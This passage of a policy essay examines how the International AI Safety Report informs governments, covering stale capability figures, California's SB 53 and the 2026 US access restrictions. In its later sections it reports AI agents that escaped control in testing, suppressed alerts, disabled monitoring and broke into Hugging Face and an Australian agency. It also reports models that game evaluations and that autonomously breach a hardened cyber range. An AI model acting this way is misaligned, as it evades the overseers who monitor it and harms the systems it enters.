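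In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and nineteen co-authors argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. It could do so, for example, through incentives for testing before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues list fifteen similar goals, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The two camps agree on most of what a government should do first, but still disagree about how long it may wait before it restricts what developers build.

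California has tried both approaches. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, the state's disclosure law. The demand for evidence delayed regulation, but it also led to a law that produces evidence. Whether that law was worth the delay depends on what happened inside the companies during that year, and the state had little means of knowing this without a disclosure law.

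### Too cautious or too alarming

A group of experts may word its findings too mildly even when the evidence is good. In a 2013 article, Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared climate projections with later observations. They found that scientists had underestimated key changes more often than they had overestimated them, especially in the IPCC's reports on physical science. They called this habit "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism. Predicting too much harms a scientist's reputation more than predicting too little.

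When a committee can't agree on the size of an effect, leaving it out of an estimate amounts to counting it as zero. In 2007 the IPCC couldn't agree on how to estimate faster ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica, so it left this out of its projected sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The report said so, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. Six years later, the top of the IPCC's projected range for 2100 was 98 centimetres.

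The Report is less likely to make this mistake because it needs no line-by-line approval and its writers can describe a contested risk without agreeing on how large it is. But AI experts have also underestimated AI progress, as they did in the FrontierMath forecast. In his note on OpenAI's o3 in the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, the Chair admitted that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought the model's result on an abstract reasoning test was out of reach.

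Both errors concern capabilities, however, and the effects of a capability on society can come much later or be much weaker than people expect. The 2026 edition found no effect of AI on overall employment, despite rapid adoption. Someone who raised every estimate of harm because forecasters had underestimated mathematics scores could easily overestimate the harm.

Other critics think the Report is already too dramatic. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member, feared that policymakers would conclude from the interim edition that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. The 2026 edition is open to a similar criticism, because it gives eight pages to loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues call hypothetical, and seven to cyberattacks, of which there are documented cases. Busy officials may well assume that the risk with more pages is more important.

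Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this objection further in *AI Snake Oil*, as quoted by Casper and colleagues. They consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. The missed mathematics forecast gives their argument some support. If experts can't predict a test score two years ahead, their probability estimates for an unprecedented catastrophe deserve little trust.

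But a government that declines to give a number and does nothing is still acting as though the probability were below its threshold, and it has no more data for that belief than for the opposite one. Severity matters too, because a very large *H* lowers the threshold. The agent attacks of summer 2026 also make the section's length easier to defend.

The complaint about standing is strongest where the Report presents opposing views without indicating how many experts hold each. "Some" experts could be a handful or half the field. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5%. Most of the people invited didn't answer, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. Still, a minister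 who knows these figures can see that the concern isn't confined to a fringe and that the typical respondent thinks such an outcome improbable.

Counting opinions doesn't bring the camps closer together. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, build consensus between them. NeurIPS has the experts, but Casper and colleagues count Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta among the twenty organisations with the most papers there in 2023. Before relying on a consensus formed at NeurIPS, a government would want to know how many of the people behind it worked for companies the government might regulate.

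## Keeping the picture current

A finding can be correct, well worded and widely trusted but still describe AI systems that developers have since replaced. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". How much this matters depends on how old the evidence is when a government uses it and on how fast AI is changing.

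### From event to decision

One of the edition's headline findings is that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The figure comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The edition gives a time horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate and just over two hours at 50%. These numbers match METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the finding can be traced from the model's release to the ministers who read about it.

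| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Event to measurement | METR tested GPT-5 around the time of its release in August 2025 | Weeks at most |
| Measurement to publication | METR published the result the same month | Days or weeks |
| Publication to evidence cut-off | The writers used evidence published before December 2025 | Nearly four months |
| Cut-off to edition | The edition came out on 3 February 2026 | Two months |
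| Edition to reader | Ministers discussed it in India on 20 February | 17 days |
| Reader to decision | A government drafts, adopts and enforces a measure | Months to years |

The finding was therefore about six months old on the day the edition appeared.

The first two steps went unusually fast here because METR already had its tasks and could get access to the model. Measurement takes much longer when nobody has a suitable test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed five months to design, build and secure its latest cyber test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). For accidents such as the agent attacks of summer 2026, the delay also depends on when somebody notices and whether they tell anyone.

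Some evidence came out just after the report's cut-off. On 10 December 2025 OpenAI announced a jump in its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into prepared systems. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August and a newer model scored 76% in November, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats*. The same month AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of its own tests.

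Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) lists Singapore's Josephine Teo among the speakers at the ministers' session in India. The ministers had a little over two weeks to absorb the report, which Transformer describes as 220 pages long. Governments had even less time with the UN Panel's first report, which came out five days before the Geneva meeting that was to discuss it.

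Many people only hear about the report's findings second-hand. In Kenya, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered a presentation of the 2026 edition at Daystar University and repeated, in the present tense, that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Elsewhere in the edition, Bengio and colleagues report that ChatGPT alone had grown from 200 million to 700 million weekly users in a year, so a user count isn't much use without its date.

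The last step is usually the longest. If a government read the edition in February 2026 and had a rule in force a year later, the half-hour finding behind that rule would be 18 months old.

### The arithmetic of staleness

If a quantity doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *a* months old understates the present value by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*). Bengio and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019. More recent estimates are shorter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80% time horizon at 4.2 months.

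| Age of the figure | Understatement if horizons double every 4 months | Understatement if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 15 months | 13 times | 4.4 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 5.9 times |

An official who opened the edition at the start of March 2026 was in the first row, counting from the evidence cut-off. If she is still using it in March 2027, she will be in the third row.

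The IPCC's main subject changes far more slowly than AI. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rises by roughly 2.5 parts per million a year, from a level of about 425, or about 4% over an IPCC assessment cycle of six to seven years. The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science had a cutoff for new papers at the end of January and came out in August. In those six months the concentration rose by about 0.3%, while an AI time horizon that doubles every four months would have almost tripled.

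The comparison is a little unfair, because carbon dioxide is one of the steadiest quantities in climate science and time horizons are among the fastest-changing in AI. A time horizon 13 times as long also doesn't make AI 13 times as dangerous or as useful. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software work, without the incomplete information and shifting constraints of a real job.

A reader who knows a figure's date and doubling time can update it herself for a few months. After 15 months, though, the four-month and seven-month doubling times give estimates that differ by a factor of three, so someone has to measure again.

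### The half-hour finding

By May 2026, three months after the edition came out, METR had made a new measurement of the 80% time horizon. It was 3 hours 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute recorded in June, more than seven times the 25 minutes in the edition. At the edition's doubling rate, agents would not have reached this level until around April 2027.

Part of the jump comes from a change of test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a new set of tasks, on which GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 214 minutes instead of just over two hours. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the new tasks raised GPT-5's 80% horizon in the same proportion as its 50% horizon, the real growth over the nine months was nearer fivefold than sevenfold, which is still a doubling about every four months.

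The writers had already seen signs of this faster rate. In their October 2025 opinion piece, Bengio and colleagues reported that the 50% time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months or less. The 2026 edition kept the seven-month doubling time. That is defensible for a projection to 2030, since one unusual model has little effect on a six-year average, but it's a poor guide to how quickly the half-hour figure would go out of date.

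Readers could also get two different impressions on the day of publication. The edition's list of key developments gives the half-hour figure. The launch press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), states that AI systems could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". Both are true, but at different success rates, which the press release doesn't explain.

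Newer measurements are less useful to governments. METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but didn't consider them robust. It also considers 50% time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May.

### The cyber finding

The 2026 edition's main finding on automated hacking was that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously, largely because they failed at long sequences of steps. Ten months later, on 1 December 2026, AISI published results that are hard to reconcile with that explanation.

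AISI's Zero Energy test is a simulated company network with three separate zones, for corporate, management and research systems. An AI agent starts on a machine with access to the network but no login for any of the zones. It has to gain administrative control of the research zone by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI deliberately built a route for the attacker into earlier tests, but not into this one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

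OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every run it completed, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available in July, failed in every attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

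The network was easier to attack than a well-defended company would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the protections built into Windows, and nobody was watching for intruders. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines outside them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI considers the results a minimum, since better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve them.

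The test shows that the reason Bengio and colleagues gave for thinking autonomous attacks were limited no longer holds for the newest models, though it doesn't show that the edition was wrong about real attacks in 2025. Doubling times are little help with such a finding, because a test of OpenAI's generally available models in August 2026 would have recorded only failures, and the next release succeeded where they failed.

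The NCSC now advises organisations to treat their own cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The evidence in the 2026 edition is just as old, so a ministry would be wise to read the section on cyberattacks with the same suspicion.

Other parts of that section have lasted better because they don't depend on how good the best model is in a given month. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody could tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI, and that safeguards which block attackers can also hamper defenders.

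### The Key Updates

The Report's organisers introduced the Key Updates in 2025 to deal with this problem. When the first full edition came out in January, reasoning models were new and their importance was uncertain, but by October millions of people were using them every day. In their opinion piece, Bengio and colleagues also worried that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving.

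The first key update, on capabilities and their risks, was published on 15 October 2025, according to *First key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The changes it highlighted included a rise in leading systems' scores since the start of the year, from about 5% to 25%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields. The best models' success rate at producing a working exploit for a known software flaw in one attempt had risen from below 10% to almost 30%. But success rates in simulated customer service remained below 40%.

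The second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the same department's *Second key update* (2025). AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* notes that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but nobody could say how well the frameworks worked. A short update suits a count like this, which can change within months, but finding out whether the frameworks work takes much longer.

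The updates kept much of the Report's review process. Australia's panel member was involved in both updates, and the four Australian organisations that contributed to them also reviewed the 2026 edition. This suggests that a short document can get outside comments without taking a year.

Still, the updates were a limited remedy. The first came eight and a half months after the January 2025 edition, by which time the 50% time horizon had at least tripled. The second came only six weeks later, and ten weeks before the next full edition. They covered only a few subjects, so readers couldn't tell whether the rest of the January text still held. They were also separate documents, so the January edition still contains the old figures. And because the updates relied on published research, they could get findings to readers sooner after publication but couldn't speed up the measurements themselves.

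As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a Key Update since the February 2026 edition, and the organisers do not appear to have announced a third edition. By the same point in 2025, both earlier updates were out. The Australian department's pages, last revised on 1 June, still list only two updates. At the session in India in February, Bengio promised continued support for this kind of reporting, but Digital Watch mentions no date. The newest evidence in the latest edition is now a year old, so at a four-month doubling time, its time horizons are too short by a factor of eight.

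### Ways to update faster

Publishing full editions more often would help, with most of the benefit coming from the first extra edition each year. With two months between cut-off and publication, the evidence in an annual edition is two months old at the start and 14 months old when the next edition arrives. Halfway through, when the evidence is eight months old, a quantity that doubles every four months has grown to 4 times its value at the cut-off. With an edition every six months, it would have grown to 2.4 times that value by the halfway point, and with one every three months, to 1.8 times. More frequent editions can't bring this below 1.4 times unless the writers also shorten the two months of production.

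Even two full editions a year would take a lot of work. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and its planning phase alone ran from February to July 2025. Panel members have other jobs, and if full drafts reached them twice a year, many would probably read less carefully or leave the work to junior staff. The organisers would lose some review and government support to update a lot of text that didn't need it. The capability figures and the findings about what AI can't yet do go out of date quickly, but an explanation of how developers train models, or of why economists disagree about jobs, can wait a year.

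#### Bulletins triggered by a defined change

The writers could mark those findings in advance. Next to each "cannot yet", they would state what observation would overturn it, and next to each fast-moving number, how much it could change before they issued a correction. When either condition was met, the Chair would publish a correction of a page or two that identified the outdated sentence, gave the new evidence and explained which other findings it affected. If the time horizon doubled every four months, issuing a correction at each doubling would mean three a year, while waiting for it to quadruple would mean one every eight months.

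Bengio has already done something similar without a trigger, when he added a note on OpenAI's o3 model to the January 2025 edition. Fixing the trigger beforehand would make it harder to accuse him of timing a warning to influence a summit or a vote. Governments would also know which change would produce a bulletin, so if none had appeared, they could all assume that the marked finding still held.

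This depends on somebody watching the evidence all year and on tests that can still detect a change. People could also disagree about whether a trigger had been met. If the trigger for the cyber finding had been an attack carried out from start to finish without human help, the writers would have had to decide whether one in a simulated network with a faulty router counted. With only a few days for review, they would sometimes get such decisions wrong, so they would need a way to withdraw a bulletin as publicly as they had issued it.

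#### Thematic briefs

The UN Panel plans to revise its first report during the year and to publish thematic briefs as developments arise, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. It has already reacted faster than an annual cycle allows. By 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, it had published an assessment that identified weaknesses in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the training of the agents, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

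Unlike a number, a brief can explain why something happened, and experts on the subject can review it without involving everyone else. But the panel decides which subjects get one. If there is no brief on biological weapons, governments can't tell whether nothing has changed or nobody has had time to write one.

#### A live set of indicators

Bengio and colleagues recommend monitoring concrete indicators, including tests on real-world tasks and the rate of algorithmic innovation. Climate science has a good model for this. Since 2023, Piers Forster and colleagues have published yearly updates of key climate indicators, such as human-caused warming and the remaining carbon budget, using methods close to the IPCC's. They work outside the IPCC and don't need any government's approval, so they can update the figures every year without waiting for the next full assessment.

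AISI's Trends Report could supply part of such a set for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes it as a regular publication based on the institute's own tests. The first edition found that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier, and that the length of some cyber tasks they could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. It also tracked safeguards, and reported that AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours with a later generation.

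The weak point is that AI tests stop being useful as models improve. Instruments that measured carbon dioxide in 1958 would still give a usable reading today, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Once models reach the top score on a test, their results level off on a chart, and an official could wrongly conclude that the models have stopped improving. Whoever maintains the set of indicators would have to keep harder tests in reserve and run old and new ones side by side for a while, so that readers could tell a change in the models from a change in the test. Many governments would also want institutes from more than one country to do the measuring.

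The bulletins probably offer the most benefit for the effort of these options, and the writers could use the indicators to decide when one is due. They would lose less government support than a similar shortcut would at the IPCC, because no government formally approves the Report's text anyway. However, panel members would be less familiar with the bulletins, and a member who received a two-page bulletin the day before could do little more than forward it to a minister.

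## Using the Report in national decisions

A minister can receive a finding from the Report in time to use it, believe it and understand AI better as a result, yet still do what she would have done without it. Outsiders can easily mistake this for influence, because officials who have already made up their minds also like to quote a respected source.

### Citation and use

Evidence that a government has used the Report comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

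- Republished: the government puts the Report or a summary of it on its own website. Its officials could have read it.
- Cited: a consultation paper, official report or law refers to a finding. Somebody read at least that page.
- Changed position: the government departs from its earlier line after an edition appears, and gives the finding as a reason.
- Changed measure: the government adopts a rule that it would otherwise have left out or written differently.

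The top grade depends on what would have happened without the Report, which nobody can observe. Investigators have to infer it from earlier drafts, dates, minutes and comparisons with governments that took the same step independently.

A citation of the Report is weak evidence that it changed a decision, because officials may also cite it for measures they would have taken anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the Report changed a certain measure, and that officials would cite it 90% of the time if it did and 60% of the time if it didn't. Finding a citation then raises the chance from 20% to only about 27%.

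The grades can also miss real influence. Transformer reported that Bengio and his colleagues hope the Report starts serious conversations among policymakers, and conversations leave few documents behind. Predictions of influence don't count as use. In the month the 2026 edition came out, lawyers writing on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy expected it to become a reference point for several regulatory initiatives.

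### Uptake by country

Australia is in the lowest grade. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources put the Key Updates on its website with short summaries. For the second update, it highlighted the findings that outsiders struggle to verify companies' safety commitments and that sophisticated attacks still get past safeguards. The page doesn't connect either finding to an Australian measure. The government announced an AI safety institute on 25 November 2025, the day the second update appeared, but the update may not have prompted this, because Australia had already signed a statement in favour of such institutes in Seoul in May 2024.

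The UK publishes the Report too, though this says little about use because the UK commissioned it.

The Report's influence on the EU is harder to judge. Bengio was one of the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the 2025 edition, was a vice-chair. The chapter singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, all of which the Report also covers. This overlap isn't good evidence of influence, because the recitals of the EU's AI Act already mention weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control, and the European Parliament voted for the Act two months before the interim report came out. The Report could have affected the code through the shared drafters, but their involvement doesn't show that it did.

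In 2025, researchers at a government-backed conference in Singapore wrote the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities that they described as building on the Report. But they weren't officials, and the priorities don't bind Singapore.

Canada, India and China have all taken part in the Report, but taking part doesn't count as using it. They have no grade, rather than a grade of zero, because grading them would mean going through their consultations, standards and laws, many of them in Chinese.

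The best evidence comes from California, which isn't a country and has no seat on the Expert Advisory Panel.

### From the evidence dilemma to a duty in California

After vetoing SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models, Governor Newsom consulted a group of experts. They published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June 2025, less than five months after the Report's first full edition. They wrote that they "build directly" on the Report, and they took from it their definition of artificial general intelligence, much of their account of what AI can do, and the division of risks into three groups. For newer findings, such as evidence of rising biological capabilities, they relied heavily on companies' system cards.

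They also quoted the Report's description of the evidence dilemma in full. They concluded that the gaps in the evidence were a reason to consider measures that produce more of it: public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and "adverse event reporting", a system for reporting harm after a model is in use.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Amendments in July, about three weeks after the experts' report, added duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) opened its analysis of the amended bill by quoting the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma", and stated that the bill sought to implement the experts' recommendations. The committee also described Newsom's veto as a response to the "evidence dilemma", although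 he issued the veto four months before the Report's first full edition and the passage the committee quotes from him doesn't use the term. A later analysis by the committee opens with the veto rather than the Report.

The California legislature names the expert group in the findings of the enacted law, SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The Office of the Governor of California (2025) also cited the group's work when Newsom signed the law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the law adopts key elements of the experts' report. Developers send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex.

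The link between the experts' report and the law is therefore strong. The dates fit, and the people who passed the law said where it came from. The link between the International AI Safety Report and the experts' recommendations is weaker, because several other things could have led to the same duty:

- SB 1047 already required developers to report safety incidents when Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the interim report.
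- Developers had made voluntary promises about safety. Senator Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way of turning these into law so that every company had to compete on the same terms.
- Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.
- New York's legislature approved a similar measure in June 2025, the month in which the Californian experts finished.
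- The experts had other evidence for disclosure. They drew on tobacco companies' suppression of research and on oil companies' internal knowledge of climate change.

The people involved also overlap. Bommasani has written for both reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the Californian group, had co-signed the 2023 proposal for an international panel on AI safety. Bengio reviewed the Californian draft. All three would have known the argument for producing more evidence even if no edition of the International AI Safety Report had appeared.

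California's grade is therefore clearly "cited" and perhaps "changed position". The Report gave legislators a clear and respectable argument for passing a disclosure law while the evidence was still thin, which mattered because the governor had demanded more evidence in an earlier veto. But the incident-reporting duty would probably exist without the Report. If a draft the experts wrote before January 2025 lacked adverse event reporting, that would be a good reason to raise the grade.

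The legislature also made important choices that neither report can explain. The committee proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, in line with the experts' support for third-party assessment, but the enacted law does not require them. In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require such audits, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions, but the final version instead lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

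In the July draft, a reportable incident included a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". The enacted definition leaves out property damage. This smaller change turned out to matter more, because the attack on Hugging Face a year later might not be reportable.

### Why governments with the same picture act differently

The UK and California show that a good picture of AI risk can achieve little by itself. The table applies the four conditions that any controller has to meet.

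| Condition | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | To understand and reduce AI risks, with no legal limit specific to frontier models | To stop unfair business practices and public nuisances, and to make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks |
| Power to act | Mostly persuasion | Subpoenas, lawsuits and the duties in SB 53 |
| A model of the process | The Report and AISI's own research | The 2025 experts' report, which draws on the Report |
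| A way to observe | AISI's tests, when developers give it access | Companies' reports and their answers to the state's questions |

The UK's process is probably the better one to follow. The UK pays for the Report's secretariat, and its AISI tests the newest models. But the tests are voluntary, and later in 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Politico's reporting in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain US organisations could use it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Still, a British minister who concluded that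 Mythos 5.1 was too dangerous would have no obvious way to stop Anthropic from releasing it in America.

California has far more power because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, but it is weaker at observation. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, complains that OpenAI hasn't answered his office's detailed questions about its incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Midas Project, an advocacy group, also argued in July 2026 that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53, the state's disclosure law, by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required transparency report.

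California's goals of AI safety and economic gain also conflict. The Los Angeles Times describes $366 billion of AI-related venture capital flowing into the state in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helping to turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state cannot learn from any assessment of AI risk how much of this money it should be willing to lose for the sake of safety.

The federal government has different goals again. It has opposed state rules on frontier AI because it fears that overregulation will slow development, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. But in 2026 it restricted new models more abruptly than California ever had, because it also wanted to keep dangerous hacking tools away from foreigners and criminals.

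Even when a government is the victim of an AI incident, the evidence and the people involved may be outside its jurisdiction. When OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government agency in June 2026, the records and the people who ran the test were in another country. A government can sometimes get around this by going to court. British Columbia, for example, has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting in the province, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

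### The American access restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave it only to chosen partners. The federal government began to restrict access itself in June:

- In early June, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.
- On 12 June, the Department of Commerce reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, write Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress. The directive blocked foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline days after launching them.
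- In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of partners. On the day OpenAI announced this, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.
- On 30 June, the export controls ended.

Officials restricted GPT-5.6 before they had finished assessing it. They did have a comparison with Mythos, and both OpenAI and the administration considered the two models "on par", according to a source cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). Mythos had worried Washington because of what its own developer reported. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved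 customers*).

The Report can't have supplied the decisive fact, because its evidence ended in December 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Its 2026 edition also stated that AI couldn't yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously, and an official who relied on that statement would have been less inclined to restrict Mythos.

It isn't clear who was in control. The order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, and the request to OpenAI came from the White House. OpenAI's chief executive told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that by mid-July two people had told CNBC that the administration was choosing who could use the newest models, while a White House official denied that it gives approvals for releases. The administration finished a voluntary framework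 for testing models in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The US federal government has plenty of power but, for its size, limited means of observing AI. Its testing centre in the Commerce Department receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and now reports informally to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Foreign governments can no longer read its results, and Congress has asked why it stopped publishing.

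For the companies' own conduct, the administration relies on an accord that the largest developers signed in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed in December to set up internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also promised to announce a process to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. This promise closely matches the problem raised by the summer's break-ins, which suggests that officials were reacting to them.

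### The reaction to the agent incidents

In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards, but the attack began during an internal test. The mistake could affect the remedy, since a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have prevented this attack.

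In California's lawsuit of 16 November, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". His 31-page complaint rests on two older legal grounds, unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he objects to. He is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so for a company of OpenAI's size the court-ordered changes would matter much more than the fines.

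Most of the state's reported evidence comes from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but notes that these weren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company that expects its disclosures to end up in a complaint may disclose less next time, and California depends on such disclosures for its picture of AI.

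OpenAI replies that it has investigated the incidents openly and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The Report's February edition described models that game their tests and behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Bonta could use this to argue that OpenAI had fair warning, while OpenAI could cite it to show that the problem affects the whole industry. Neither the press accounts above nor AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) mentions the Report as part of the state's case.

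### Unnecessary, or groundwork?

The simplest reading of 2026 is that governments didn't need the Report. The American government acted without having backed the latest edition, a developer's warning prompted the access restrictions, and break-ins prompted the lawsuit. On this view, officials respond to events and to the companies involved, and a review of published research comes too late to affect their decisions.

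The other reading is that the Report and similar work had helped officials understand such events. In 2023, many officials would have mistaken an agent's attack on a stranger's computers for an ordinary software fault. By 2026 they had terms for the problem, and California had a law on critical safety incidents. People who had already heard that AI was getting better at hacking may also have found a warning about Mythos easier to believe.

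Both readings fit the fact that governments acted, so deciding between them takes more specific evidence. The best evidence would be documents written before the events, such as a White House briefing from early 2026 or a memo by Bonta's lawyers from before July. The case that the Report laid the groundwork would be strong if these documents relied on it to explain why a model like Mythos would be dangerous or why internal tests needed watching, and weak if they cited only company documents and classified tests.

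Comparing governments would also help. If the Report prepared officials for the incidents, those who knew it should have understood what happened faster or asked better questions than those who didn't. California's complaint about testing is more precise than Pennsylvania's statement about a release. But Bonta had three more months and his own investigation, and the company was in his state. Any of these could explain the difference.

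The government would probably have imposed the access restrictions even if the Report had never existed, because the developer had warned it directly about a model that no edition covered. The Report's influence on the lawsuit is less clear. The Report played at least some part in the debate that led to California's incident law, but Bonta's two claims rest on other laws. Its influence may be easier to find in a country like Australia, whose government has no domestic frontier developer to question.

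## What a shared assessment can do when nobody directs the states

No higher authority can order the United States or China to slow AI development. Even if the Report led every government to believe the same true account of AI, and to know that the others believed it too, they might still fail to act safely together. Pouget and colleagues regard shared scientific understanding as necessary for progress on problems such as climate change and radiation, but they add that it doesn't guarantee cooperation. A small example shows when shared understanding is enough.

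### Two states in a race

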